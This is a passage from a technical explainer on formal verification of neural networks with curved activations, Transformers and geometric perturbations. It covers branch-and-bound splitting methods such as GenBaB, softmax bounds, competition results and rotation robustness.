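| 1/4 | 8 | −0.00067 |

After twenty rounds there are about a million pieces, and the worst bound is about −4 × 10⁻¹⁴. It never reaches 0, because the chord of a curved arc lies strictly below the arc, however short the arc is. The program therefore keeps every piece and goes on cutting. (If the property were h(x) > 0, it would be false, and the first input the program tried would be a counterexample.)

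These lines are already the best that a program can draw for each neuron separately, so looking for better ones would not help. *Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification* (2024), which gives a method for finding the best lines around a sigmoid, also notes that even tight relaxations sometimes fail to settle whether a property holds. A program that applied the rule σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z) would finish at once here, but a margin can be zero for many other reasons.

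### With a positive margin the search ends

Suppose that h is at least m everywhere on the allowed set, with m > 0, and that the verifier splits inputs. On a box of width w, the input of a first-layer neuron has a range of width at most w times the sum of its absolute weights. The neuron's relaxation gap is then at most a constant times w². Linear bound propagation multiplies this gap by the weights of later layers and adds it to the error at the output. The ranges of later neurons are also at most proportional to w, so their gaps are again at most proportional to w². The total error is therefore at most Kw² for some constant K, and the lower bound on the box is at least

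m − Kw².

This is positive when w is below √(m/K), so once every remaining box is that narrow, the program can discard them all and the search ends.

In the sigmoid example, adding just 0.001 to the output gives a margin of m = 0.001. On pieces that do not cross 0, K is 0.096/8 = 0.012, so the formula requires widths below 0.29. Eight pieces of width 1/4 are therefore enough, which matches the table because −0.00067 + 0.001 is positive.

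The number of boxes is a different matter. If each of d inputs ranges over an interval of width W, pieces of width √(m/K) fill the set in about

(W √(K/m))^d

boxes. Take W = 1, K = 1 and m = 0.01, which means ten pieces per input. With 5 inputs, as in some small controllers, there are 100,000 boxes, which a computer can handle. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, and the count is 10³⁰⁷². Even a single cut per input would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes, a number with 925 digits. Halving the margin multiplies the count by 2^(d/2), which is less than 6 for 5 inputs and 2¹⁵³⁶ for the picture.

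These figures assume that every box must be as small as the smallest. In practice, a program splits a box only where its bound fails, and for images it usually splits neurons instead. The constant K can also be far larger than 1, because it contains products of weights from successive layers.

### Conditions for convergence

Narrow pieces guarantee a proof, but the program still has to produce them. *Optimization and Abstraction* (2019) gives a termination proof for Charon, a verifier that splits inputs and accepts a tolerance δ. In each region Charon first searches for an input where the correct class leads by at most δ, and stops if it finds one. Otherwise it computes a region that contains all possible outputs. The proof assumes that

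- every cut leaves parts whose diameter is smaller than the original by at least a fixed factor,
- the diameter of the computed output region is at most a fixed multiple of the diameter of the input region.

After enough cuts, the output region has a diameter below δ/2, so each score varies by less than δ/2 across it. If the correct class leads by more than δ at the input that the search found, it therefore leads throughout the region, and the bound succeeds. The proof only requires the error to shrink in proportion to the width, so it also covers ReLU networks.

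The paper is too generous in treating any cut that avoids the edge of the region as satisfying its assumption about cuts. Repeatedly cutting the same side of a square produces ever thinner strips, but their diameter never falls below the length of the other side. Always halving the longest side satisfies the assumption, but in 3,072 dimensions each cut is only guaranteed to reduce the diameter to about 0.9999 times its previous value.

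Neuron splitting needs the same fairness. A program that always splits the neuron with the best predicted improvement may keep passing over one whose error matters only after other splits. Splitting the neuron with the widest remaining range every so often would prevent this. This matters more in verifiers such as that of Shi and colleagues, which saves time by not recomputing the other neurons' ranges after a split. Splitting a neuron in an early layer then leaves the ranges in later layers as wide as before, so the program has to split those neurons too.

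Neuron splitting also creates empty cases, which no input can satisfy, such as one that requires x and −x to both lie between 1/2 and 1. For a ReLU network, a linear program detects all of them once every neuron is fixed as active or inactive. In a smooth network, restricting a deep neuron's input to a range puts a nonlinear constraint on x. The linear program uses only a relaxation of that constraint, so it may fail to detect a case that is only just empty.

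Kannan and Barton (2017), in *The cluster problem in constrained global optimization*, worked out how narrow a region must be before branch and bound can discard it as infeasible. Suppose that every point in a region of width w violates the constraints by more than ε, and that the error in the relaxed constraints is at most τw^β. In the worst case, branch and bound can discard the region only when w is at most (ε/τ)^(1/β), so regions that nearly satisfy the constraints must be split many times.

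Barely empty cases need not stop a verifier from finishing if it minimises over all the relaxed constraints together. When all the relaxation gaps are small, any point that satisfies those constraints is close to an actual computation of the network, where h is at least m, so the bound on a barely empty case is still positive. Plain bound propagation doesn't guarantee this, because it minimises over inputs that violate the case's assumptions.

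### Why boxes pile up near the minimum

A verifier can discard large boxes where h is far above zero, so most of the boxes it has to split are near the point where h is smallest. Researchers in global optimisation, the search for the lowest value of a function with many dips, call this build-up of small boxes the cluster problem, which Du and Kearfott analysed in 1994. Global optimisation programs stop when their lower bound is within a tolerance of the true minimum. A verifier stops when its lower bound is above zero, which means it is within the margin m of the minimum, so m acts as the tolerance.

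Near a smooth minimum inside the allowed set, h is roughly m + λr²/2, where r is the distance from the minimum and λ measures the curvature. So h is below 2m within a radius of about √(2m/λ). If the error shrank only in proportion to w, boxes in this region would need widths proportional to m. Because the radius shrinks only like √m, the number of boxes would grow like (1/m)^(d/2). With an error of Kw², the box widths and the radius are both proportional to √m, so the number of boxes near the minimum doesn't depend on m.

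It still depends on K. Wechsung, Schaber and Barton (2013), in *The cluster problem revisited*, counted how many boxes suffice to cover the region around the minimum, with λ as the curvature in the flattest direction:

| Error constant K | Boxes for d inputs | d = 5 | d = 3,072 |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to λ/8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| λ/8 to λ/4 | 1 + 2d | 11 | 6,145 |
| λ/4 to 3λ/8 | 1 + 2d² | 51 | about 19 million |
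| 4λ | 4^(d−1) × (4 + 2d) | 3,584 | about 10¹⁸⁵² |

Tighter lines around each neuron lower K, so they can make an otherwise impossible search easy without changing how fast the error shrinks. In *Quasi Branch and Bound for Smooth Global Optimization*, Dym (2020) puts the total work at a constant times log(1/tolerance) and notes that the constant can be very large for badly conditioned problems, which are much flatter in some directions than in others. The logarithm appears because Dym counts the boxes at every scale, while Wechsung and colleagues count only those closest to the minimum. Image classifiers may be badly conditioned, since many combinations of pixel changes barely affect the scores.

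The analysis by Wechsung and colleagues also assumes a single minimum in the interior, at the centre of its box. In robustness verification, the worst input often lies at a corner of the allowed set, with many pixels changed by the full ε. Near such a corner, h can rise in proportion to the distance from the minimum, which is much faster than r², so the program can discard larger boxes. Kannan and Barton found that constrained problems can sometimes avoid clustering even when the error is proportional to w. At the opposite extreme, h is flat in the sigmoid example, so every point is a minimum and the cluster fills the whole interval.

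Optimisation researchers have several remedies. *Domain reduction techniques for global NLP and MINLP optimization* (2017), a survey, describes tests that prove a box around a known minimum contains no other minimum, so the program can remove the box. Another method, αBB, adds a quadratic term to the function to make it convex, or bowl-shaped, so that its minimum is easy to find. Near an isolated minimum the function is often convex already, so the added term is zero and the bound is exact. Dym notes that αBB can therefore find an exact minimum in finitely many steps, if the program solves the convex subproblems exactly. αBB could even prove h ≥ 0 with a margin of zero, as long as h touches zero only at isolated points with positive curvature in every direction. However, it needs bounds on the second derivatives of the whole network, and a function of 3,072 inputs has more than four million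 second derivatives.

A bound whose error shrinks like w³ would reduce clustering further. Kumar and Bajaj (2026), in *A Cubic Underestimator for Deterministic Global Optimization*, propose one that subtracts a cubic term, (Θ/6)‖y − x‖³, from a quadratic approximation around x. Their choice of Θ is meant to make the result concave in each coordinate, so that its minimum lies at a corner of the box. They report fewer boxes and less computing time than αBB on 130 test problems, but their argument is flawed because the cubic term has no curvature at x and so cannot make the function concave there. For y² on [−1, 1], expanded around 0, their condition allows Θ = 0.6, and the corners then give a lower bound of 0.9 for a function whose minimum is 0. Even a repaired version would have to check 2^d corners for d input dimensions, which is infeasible for images.

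### How much a tolerance gives up

Exact ties should be rare in trained networks. Adding any nonzero constant to h removes a tie, so for a given network and input set only one value of that constant makes the margin exactly zero, and training is unlikely to produce that value. A small tolerance should also leave few properties undecided. If margins were spread evenly between 0 and 10, a tolerance of 0.001 would leave about one property in ten thousand undecided.

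Some properties have a zero margin by design. To prove that a controller brings a machine to rest at a target, engineers often look for an energy-like function that decreases everywhere except at the target, where the change is exactly zero. A tolerant verifier cannot prove this condition on a region that includes the target, so engineers commonly exclude a small neighbourhood of the target and deal with it separately.

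Ties explain few of the cases that verifiers leave undecided on image classifiers. Shi and colleagues tested 100 handwritten digits on each of eight sigmoid and tanh networks, for 800 cases in total. Their verifier proved 585, and an attack program found counterexamples for 34. The other 181, more than a fifth, stayed open. On two of the networks, splitting proved no additional images. Shi and colleagues suggest that the initial bounds were too loose, possibly because these networks were not trained for robustness. A tolerance helps little in such cases unless it is about as large as the error in the bounds.

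## How current verifiers split curved functions

GenBaB is the most general method for splitting curved functions. Shi and colleagues built it into α,β-CROWN, which won the yearly verification competition every time from 2023 to 2026. GenBaB works on any network whose functions a program can enclose between straight lines or planes. Two earlier verifiers, VeriNet and Marabou, could refine their bounds on sigmoid networks, using different methods.

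### VeriNet and Marabou

VeriNet, which Patrick Henriksen and Alessio Lomuscio published in 2020, runs branch and bound on sigmoid and tanh networks using a commercial linear-programming solver.

Shi and colleagues compared VeriNet with GenBaB on 100 handwritten digits per network. On three sigmoid networks, VeriNet proved 65, 81 and 56 digits robust, and GenBaB proved 71, 83 and 62. On three tanh networks of the same sizes, VeriNet proved 31, 30 and 16, and GenBaB proved 65, 78 and 59. Little of this difference comes from splitting. α,β-CROWN already proved 65, 72 and 58 on the tanh networks without any splits, because its lines around each curve were better than VeriNet's. VeriNet was not tested on the convolutional networks in the comparison because the solver it uses needs a paid licence for networks of that size, and the vendor refused the researchers an academic one.

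In 2022, Haoze Wu and colleagues added a method for sigmoids, based on counterexample-guided refinement, to Marabou, a verifier from the same line of work as Reluplex. A solver first searches for a violation in a loose version of the problem, in which each sigmoid's output may lie anywhere between its bounding lines. If it finds none, the property holds. If it finds one, the program runs the real network on that input. If the real network also violates the property, the property fails. Otherwise, the program tightens the bounds where the false violation shows they are too loose, then runs the solver again.

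For example, suppose the false violation gives a sigmoid the input 1 and the output 0.8, when the true output is 0.731. The tangent to the curve at 1 excludes this point and is a valid upper bound for all inputs above about −2.2. If the neuron's input range extends below that, the program has to treat the lower part separately.

This method spends effort only on neurons that matter for an apparent violation. But it has the same difficulty as splitting when the margin is zero, since a new false violation can always appear closer to the curve. On three of the four sigmoid networks in Shi and colleagues' comparison, Marabou proved 65, 75 and 63 digits, against 71, 83 and 92 for GenBaB. (Its published count for the fourth is higher than the number of digits that could be robust, a problem taken up under wrong verdicts.)

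### One round of GenBaB

GenBaB treats a network as a graph of nodes, each of which computes a function such as a weighted sum, an activation or a product. If linear bound propagation alone fails, GenBaB starts the usual branch-and-bound search, except that each subproblem is now a list of ranges for the nodes. In each round, it chooses a node z with range [l, u] and a point p inside that range, then splits the subproblem into one where z has the range [l, p] and one where it has [p, u]. A graphics processor handles many subproblems at once. As in Beta-CROWN, each assumption introduced by a split adds a term to the bound, which is now −β(z − p) for z ≥ p and β(z − p) for z ≤ p.

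The program splits the range of a node rather than the input to one particular function, because one node can feed several functions. An LSTM (long short-term memory network), for example, is a recurrent network that updates a memory at each step. The memory's value goes into both a product and a tanh, so splitting its range once tightens the bounds on both.

### Where to cut

For a ReLU the only sensible cut is at 0. For a curve, the middle of the range is the obvious choice but often not the best one. Shi and colleagues measure a cut by its tightness loss, the total area between the upper and lower lines after the cut:

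loss(p) = ∫ from l to p of (upper₁ − lower₁) dz + ∫ from p to u of (upper₂ − lower₂) dz.

The subscripts mark the lines that the program draws on the left and right pieces. For a ReLU, the loss is zero at p = 0. If a node feeds several functions, the program adds their losses.

A sigmoid bends downwards on [0, 5], so the chord is a lower bound and any tangent is an upper bound. With the tangent at the middle of each piece, the area between the bounds is 0.89 before any cut and 0.21 after a cut at 2.5. The best cut is near 2.1, closer to the strongly curved end, and leaves 0.18, so the position of the cut matters here, but much less than making the cut.

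Finding the best cut point p during the search would take too long, so GenBaB computes it beforehand. For each kind of function in the network, it goes through the possible ranges between −5 and 5 and stores the best cut point for each. During the search, it uses the point stored for the range closest to the actual one, or the middle of the actual range if that point falls outside it. An imperfect table can slow the search but cannot cause a wrong verdict, because the two pieces always cover the whole range.

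For functions of one input, the endpoints of the ranges are spaced 0.01 apart, which gives about 500,000 ranges and a 4-megabyte table. A product has two inputs, each with its own range, so even with a spacing of 0.1 there are about 25 million combinations and the table takes 800 megabytes. A third input at the same spacing would multiply the number of combinations by about 5,000. The tables are built once per network, which took 49 seconds for a sigmoid network and about 12 minutes for an LSTM or a vision Transformer.

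### Which node to cut

GenBaB chooses each cut using an estimate called BBPS (bound propagation with shortcuts). Trying every possible cut and keeping the one that gives the best bounds would be ideal, but each trial requires a full round of bound propagation.

Suppose the candidate is a node z. The program draws new lines around the functions that z feeds, once for each piece of the range. It doesn't need to start again from the output, because the other ranges stay as they were and it has stored the linear bounds for the later part of the network. Carrying those bounds back to z gives, for each piece,

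h(x) ≥ A z + c.

BBPS skips the earlier layers, which ordinary bound propagation would now continue through. Instead, it uses the lower and upper bounds on every node that the program recorded in terms of the input x during the first pass. It substitutes the bound that fits the sign of A and minimises over the input box as usual. The results for the two pieces estimate how much the cut would help.

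BaBSR, an older score that Bunel and colleagues designed for ReLU networks, stops one stage earlier and ignores the term A z. This can make the score badly wrong for a curve. For instance, the line 0.2 + 0.1z is at least 0.6 on the range [4, 5], but its constant term is only 0.2. On a ReLU network, BBPS and BaBSR perform almost equally. Shi and colleagues verified 46.0 percent of 1,000 images with BBPS and 45.6 percent with BaBSR, and the difference disappeared when they added another standard score as a backup. On curved networks the difference can be large, as the experiments below show.

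### What the developers claim about completeness

Shi and colleagues do not claim that GenBaB is complete. With a margin of zero, the search may never end. They also do not prove that it ends when the margin is positive, and the BBPS score does not guarantee that the program eventually narrows every range that matters.

The developers of PyRAT, a French verifier, likewise call it complete only for ReLU networks, though it also accepts sigmoid and softmax. Their description appears in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), which collects the competition entries. When a "complete verifier" accepts a curved network, its completeness therefore usually applies to a different class of networks.

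### Products

Sigmoid, tanh, GELU and sine each take one number. An LSTM also multiplies, for example when it computes sigmoid(x) · tanh(y) to decide how much of its memory to output. To bound a product xy with x in [lₓ, uₓ] and y in [l_y, u_y], a program can start from the fact that x − lₓ and y − l_y are never negative. Multiplying them out gives

xy ≥ l_y x + lₓ y − lₓ l_y.

The upper ends give a second lower plane in the same way, and pairing the lower end of one variable with the upper end of the other gives two upper planes. The first plane is below the product by exactly (x − lₓ)(y − l_y). This error is zero along two edges of the rectangle and grows to the rectangle's area at the corner where x and y are both at their upper ends.

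GenBaB mixes the two planes that bound xy from below, in a proportion it tunes to raise the final bound. If x and y both range over [−1, 1], the planes are −x − y − 1 and x + y − 1, and each is 4 below xy at one corner. An equal mix is the constant −1, which is at most 2 below xy.

Splitting also reduces the error less for a product. Halving the range of one factor halves the largest error, whereas halving the input range of a smooth one-input function divides the bound on its error by four. To divide a product's largest error by four, the verifier has to halve both ranges, which creates four subproblems instead of two.

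### Attention and softmax

Transformers, the networks behind language models, contain far more products. A vision Transformer cuts a picture into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, called a token. In each attention layer, every token gets a query, a key and a value, which are also lists of numbers. The layer multiplies queries with keys to score each pair of tokens, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and uses the weights to average the values. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) works on tighter planes for the query–key products. It counts two matrix multiplications and a softmax in each attention layer and describes Transformer verification as still at a very early stage.

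In both multiplications, the two factors depend on the image. A score between a query and a key with 16 numbers each is a sum of 16 products, and each product adds its own error. The planes also treat the factors as independent, although both depend on the same image.

Softmax produces the weights. For scores s₁, …, s_K, the weight of token j is

exp(s_j) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_K)).

Each softmax weight depends on all K scores, so a table of cuts for the whole function is infeasible. GenBaB instead breaks softmax into exponentials, a sum and a division, and bounds each part. This loses some of the connection between the numerator and the denominator, which both contain exp(s_j). With two scores that each range over [−1, 1], the first weight lies between 0.12 and 0.88. But the exponentials lie between 0.37 and 2.72, and their sum between 0.74 and 5.44. Dividing these ranges as if they were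 unrelated gives a range of 0.07 to 3.69, even though a weight can never exceed 1. Linear bounds are tighter because they keep some of the connection, but they still lose precision for the same reason.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, avoid this loss for one step of the calculation. When bound propagation reaches a softmax, it needs a lower bound on a weighted sum of the softmax outputs, c₁a₁ + … + c_K a_K, where the coefficients c are known and each score has a range. They find the exact minimum. Write y_j for exp(s_j) and change one y while the others stay fixed. The sum then has the form

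(c y + A)/(y + D),

where A and D do not depend on y. Its slope is (cD − A)/(y + D)², whose sign never changes, so the minimum is at one end of the range. This leaves 2^K combinations of ends. But the lowest value puts as much weight as possible on tokens with small coefficients. It is therefore enough to sort the coefficients, give the m smallest ones their highest scores and all others their lowest, and try each m from 0 to K.

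With coefficients 0, 1 and 2 and all three scores in [−1, 1], the four candidates are 1, 0.32, 0.60 and 1, so the exact minimum is 0.32. No method that uses only the coefficients and the separate score ranges can give a higher valid bound, because that requires information about how the scores vary together.

This raised the share of proved images from 20 to 78 percent on small attention networks that distinguish zeros from ones, with digits cut into 16 patches and pixel changes of up to 0.03. With all ten digits and changes of up to 0.02, the share rose from 3 to 13 percent. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also compared their method with branch and bound in α,β-CROWN on selected attention blocks. Their method proved 62.5 percent of cases in one setting and 50 percent in another, compared with 50 and 29 percent for branch and bound. It took less than a tenth of a second per case, while branch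 and bound took over four minutes. However, optimised linear bounds without splitting did better on a block with a residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output.

All these models have a single attention block. The method does no splitting, so a negative bound neither proves nor disproves the property. The method might help more inside a branch-and-bound program, where each split could narrow the score ranges.

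### How much splitting helps

To measure the effect of splitting, Shi and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes. They used adversarial training, which includes deliberately altered images in the training data. Every pixel could change by up to 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file. For each network, they removed the images that plain bound propagation could already verify and those on which an attack succeeded, then kept the first 100 of the rest. They allowed 300 seconds per image on a single graphics card from 2017.

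The table gives the number of images proved. A 4×100 network has four layers of 100 neurons. "Simple splitting" uses the BaBSR score, extended to curved functions, and makes every cut in the middle.

| Network | No splitting | Simple splitting | With BBPS | With BBPS and cut table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid 4×100 | 28 | 34 | 57 | 58 |
| Sigmoid 4×500 | 16 | 19 | 24 | 24 |
| Tanh 4×100 | 25 | 34 | 48 | 49 |
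| Sine 4×100 | 4 | 9 | 56 | 60 |
| Sine 4×500 | 4 | 7 | 21 | 22 |
| GELU 4×100 | 44 | 64 | 74 | 82 |
| GELU 4×500 | 27 | 39 | 36 | 39 |
| All 12 networks tested | 271 | 361 | 531 | 558 |

Across all twelve networks, the full method verified about twice as many images as bound propagation without splits. Most of the gain comes from choosing the right node to split. BBPS verified 170 more images than simple splitting, while the table of cuts added only 27 more, 17 of them on GELU networks. The table made almost no difference on sigmoid and tanh networks, which fits the small improvement in the sigmoid example above.

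Wider networks were much harder to verify. When the width rose from 100 to 500 neurons per layer, the number of verified images fell from 60 to 22 for sine and from 82 to 39 for GELU. More than half of the 1,200 images remained unresolved, though no attack had succeeded on any of them. Because the images were selected to be neither easy to prove nor easy to attack, these counts measure how much splitting adds on such images, not certified accuracy.

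Larger perturbations reduced the benefit for some activations. With perturbations of up to 8/255, splitting raised the count from 2 to 22 for a 4×100 sine network, but only from 34 to 35 for a GELU network.

Splitting helped much more on Transformers than on LSTMs. On an LSTM that reads a digit in seven strips, it raised the number of verified images from 82 to 84 out of 100. On two LSTMs for CIFAR-10, the number rose from 16 to 20 and from 9 to 14. On four vision Transformers with one or two layers, the total rose from 22 to 242 out of 300.

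But these Transformers also contain ReLUs, in the small ordinary networks that follow each attention layer. When Shi and colleagues split only the ReLUs, the program still proved 235 of the 300 images. Splitting the products, exponentials and divisions as well added seven. The success on Transformers therefore comes mostly from splitting ReLUs. The LSTMs have no ReLUs to split, so their results are a better guide to what splitting products achieves. The best evidence for splitting attention itself comes from three single-layer attention networks for digits, where the number of images proved, out of 500, rose from 444 to 450, from 388 to 455 and from 176 to 232. The paper doesn't report a ReLU-only run for those networks.

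### Newer branching methods

Much of the recent work on branching still concerns ReLUs. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) changes the order in which a verifier visits subproblems and covers only ReLU networks. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) builds on a rule for selecting ReLUs. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) notes that verifiers typically split piecewise-linear neurons, though splitting has also worked for other activations.

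GenBaB doesn't recompute the other neurons' ranges after a split, so they are looser than they need to be. Clip-and-Verify, a recent addition to α,β-CROWN, could help with curved functions too. It uses the constraints in each subproblem to remove parts that are already settled and to tighten the ranges inside the network, and it works with both input splitting and neuron splitting. The α,β-CROWN team, which describes the method in its entry in Kaulen and colleagues, reports that it reduced both the problem size and the running time by more than half when verifying the stability of neural controllers.

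### Curved functions in the 2026 competition

Three benchmarks in the 2026 competition test how far these methods reach outside their developers' own experiments, although the α,β-CROWN team itself proposed the one with Transformers. Ladner and colleagues report these numbers of solved instances, counting both proofs and counterexamples:

| Benchmark | Instances | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | NeuralSAT |
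|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power flow | 69 | 68 | 66 | 40 | 48 |
| Cruise control | 50 | 50 | 49 | 49 | did not enter |
| Vision Transformers | 200 | 123 | 111 | 70 | 63 |

Vibecheck, which came second overall, is a new verifier that Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Its results are close to α,β-CROWN's on all three benchmarks.

The power-flow networks, from the ML4ACOPF benchmark, predict how to run the generators in an electricity grid for a given demand. The property to verify is that the predicted plan doesn't violate the grid's physical limits by more than a set tolerance when the demand changes slightly. The first part of each network, which makes the prediction, uses only weighted sums and ReLUs. The curved functions, including sines, cosines and squares, are in a second part that calculates how far the plan violates the limits.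 The proposers put this calculation inside the network because the competition's file format could not express trigonometric functions in a specification.

The curves here come from physics, not training, and the set of formulas to bound is fixed. α,β-CROWN proved 62 instances and found counterexamples for 6. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic program that runs an attack and then bound propagation without splitting, solved 17. In Shi and colleagues' earlier test on 23 instances of this benchmark, splitting raised the number of proofs from 16 to 22, and the remaining instance had a counterexample. Splitting only ReLUs gave 21 proofs.

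The cruise-control benchmark has 50 instances, all using the same network, with a time limit of about 100 seconds each. α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples. Vibecheck and PyRAT each reported 17 counterexamples, so each contradicts at least one of α,β-CROWN's proofs. The organisers had not received a description of the benchmark when they published the results, so it is hard to say how demanding its nonlinear part is.

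The vision Transformers were the hardest of the three. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 instances and found no counterexamples. A program called ACT reported proofs for all 200, but that count is doubtful and is discussed later with other wrong verdicts. As in the CIFAR-10 experiments, the proposers had removed images that were easy to prove or to attack. Each pixel could change by up to 1/255, and the time limit was 100 seconds per image.

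The proposers also made the networks much smaller than usual so that verifiers would have a chance:

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 2 | 3 |
| Attention heads per layer | 3 | 3 |
| Patches per image | 4 | 16 |
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 59.8% | 62.2% |

Both benchmark networks have between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. The smallest model in the 2020 paper that introduced vision Transformers had 12 layers and 86 million parameters, more than a thousand times as many. It usually cut an image into 196 patches, so each attention head computed about 38,000 scores (196 × 196). A head computes 16 scores in the first benchmark network and 256 in the second, not counting scores for any extra token.

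The proposers also changed the architecture. Standard Transformers use layer normalisation, which rescales each token by the mean and spread of its own numbers, so a verifier would have to bound a square, a square root and a division for every token. The benchmark uses batch normalisation, whose scaling factors stay fixed after training, so the whole step is linear and the verifier loses no precision there. Adversarial training made both networks more robust, and the second was also trained to give tight bounds. A standard Transformer of the same size, trained in the usual way, would therefore be harder to verify.

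## Verifying against rotations, lighting changes and camera motion

In most of the specifications so far, every pixel could change a little, independently of the others. Photographs rarely change like that. A tilted camera rotates the whole picture, and a passing cloud darkens all of it at once. A formula T(x, t) can often describe such a change, where x is the original image and t is a short list of parameters, such as an angle or a brightness. If t ranges over a set B, the perturbation set is

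{ T(x, t) : t in B },

and the verifier has to prove that h(T(x, t)) > 0 for every t in B. A norm ball is the special case with one parameter per pixel, as Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, point out. (Changes with no known formula, such as snowfall, require a trained generator.)

With only a few parameters, input splitting becomes practical again, because the verifier can halve the range of an angle instead of the range of one pixel among thousands. The new difficulty is that the transformation T usually changes pixel values nonlinearly, which a verifier built for box-shaped input sets cannot represent.

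### Why a pixel box is a poor substitute

The simplest approach is to draw a box around all the altered images and give it to an ordinary verifier. A proof for the box also covers every image inside it, but the box has to be very large. Rotating a 224-by-224-pixel photograph by one degree moves its corners by 2.8 pixels, enough to turn a pixel beside a sharp edge from black to white. If every pixel gets the same range, one such pixel makes the box include almost every possible image.

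Giving each pixel its own range helps, but the box still ignores that one angle moves all the pixels together. Suppose a white dot slides from pixel A to its neighbour B as t goes from 0 to 1, so that A = 1 − t and B = t. The total brightness is always 1. Yet A and B each range over [0, 1], so the smallest box also contains an image with no dot and an image with two. For a network that computes

h = A + B − 1/2,

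the true value is always 1/2, but the minimum over the box is −1/2. If the verifier keeps both pixels as functions of t, the terms in t cancel and it obtains 1/2.

### One pixel under rotation

To rotate an image, a program goes through the pixels of the new image and works out where each one came from. If a pixel is i places to the right of the centre and j places above it, then after a clockwise rotation by θ its content comes from the point

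(i cos θ − j sin θ, i sin θ + j cos θ).

This point usually falls between pixel centres, so the program averages the four nearest pixels. In bilinear interpolation, a pixel at horizontal distance a and vertical distance b from the point gets the weight (1 − a)(1 − b).

Take an image that is black in the central row and below it, and white above. Consider the pixel ten places to the right of the centre. After a rotation by θ, it shows a point 10 sin θ above the central row. Between the last black row and the first white row, brightness equals height, so for small angles the pixel's value is

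G(θ) = min(10 sin θ, 1).

It rises almost in a straight line to 1 at 5.74°, where the point crosses into the next row of the grid, and then stays at 1.

For rotations between 0° and 10°, the interval bound is 0 ≤ G ≤ 1. With θ in degrees, a pair of linear bounds is

θ/10 ≤ G(θ) ≤ 0.003 + 0.174θ.

The area between the bounds falls from 10 to 3.7. Adding the constant 1 as a second upper bound reduces it to 2.1. A second lower line would not help, because G bends downwards and the chord is already the best lower bound. But if the verifier splits the range at 5.74°, G is almost straight on the left and constant on the right, and two lines can enclose it to within about 0.001.

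Other pixels have their kinks at other angles, so no single cut works for all of them. Rotating a 28-by-28 image by one degree moves pixels by about a fifth of a pixel width on average, and about a quarter of them cross a grid line.

### The transformation as extra layers

Mohapatra and colleagues' program, Semantify-NN, puts T in front of the network as extra layers. The combined network takes t as its input, and an ordinary verifier can then bound it over a box of parameters. For a brightness change b and a contrast change c, each pixel x becomes

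min(max((1 + c)x + b, 0), 1) = ReLU((1 + c)x + b) − ReLU((1 + c)x + b − 1).

Since x is fixed, (1 + c)x + b is linear in b and c. If the classifier uses ReLUs, the combined network is a ReLU network with two inputs, and the proof that branch and bound must end applies to it unchanged. The proof also applies to hue, saturation and lightness, as long as only one of them changes. Changing hue and saturation together multiplies two functions of the parameters, so the combined network is no longer piecewise linear.

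Mohapatra and colleagues themselves used incomplete linear bounds, with and without splitting the parameter range. They did not report the share of images proved. Instead, they searched for the largest change they could prove safe for each of 200 images and averaged the results. The proofs rule out one randomly chosen wrong class per image, so the safe range against all classes could be smaller. These are the averages for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10:

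| Change | Pixel box | Extra layers | Extra layers and splitting | Smallest change that fooled the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue, in degrees on the colour wheel | 2.8 | 24 | 108 | 118 |
| Saturation, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.019 | 0.169 | 0.389 | 0.404 |
| Lightness, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.002 | 0.080 | 0.273 | 0.303 |

The last column comes from a grid search over the parameter, so the true limit lies between the last two columns. The results with splitting can improve only slightly.

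Rotation is much harder for this method. The weight of an original pixel in a new pixel is zero at most angles and rises towards 1 within a narrow range, so straight lines fit it badly. Without splitting, Semantify-NN proved robustness to rotations of 0.6° on average for a network that reads MNIST handwritten digits, and only 0.008° for the CIFAR-10 network. Mohapatra and colleagues estimate that good results would require splitting into around 40,000 parts.

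Tighter linear bounds alone would not solve the problem. Mohapatra and colleagues proved that if a single pass of linear bounds shows a set of images to be safe, it also shows every average of them to be safe. An average of rotated digits can look like a different digit. If the network classifies it differently, no single pass can verify the rotated images, even if all of them are safe.

To reduce the computation needed for splitting, they take half a degree of rotation at a time, divide it into 100 parts, and compute each neuron's range separately for each part. They then merge the ranges and draw one pair of lines per neuron for the whole half degree. The merged range is narrower than one computed over the half degree at once. The average proved rotation rose to 46° on the digit network, where the grid search first found errors at 51°. On a network for German traffic signs, the proved rotation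 was 32° and errors first appeared at 33°, but on the CIFAR-10 network the figures were 11° and 31°.

### Lines fitted to each pixel's curve

Semantify-NN bounds the sines, cosines and weights one after another, and the errors accumulate. DeepG, a program from 2019, instead treats the pixel's value as a single function of the angle, like G above. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, describe how it finds a lower line:

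1. It computes the pixel's value at a sample of angles and finds the line that lies below all these values with the smallest average gap.
2. It computes a number L such that the gap between curve and line changes by at most L per degree.
3. It cuts the range into short pieces and evaluates the gap at the middle of each. On a piece of width s, the gap can fall below its middle value by at most Ls/2. If the curve might dip below the line somewhere, the program moves the line down far enough to rule this out.

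The last two steps turn a line that fits the samples into a bound that holds at every angle. Lipschitz optimisation bounds a function using its greatest rate of change.

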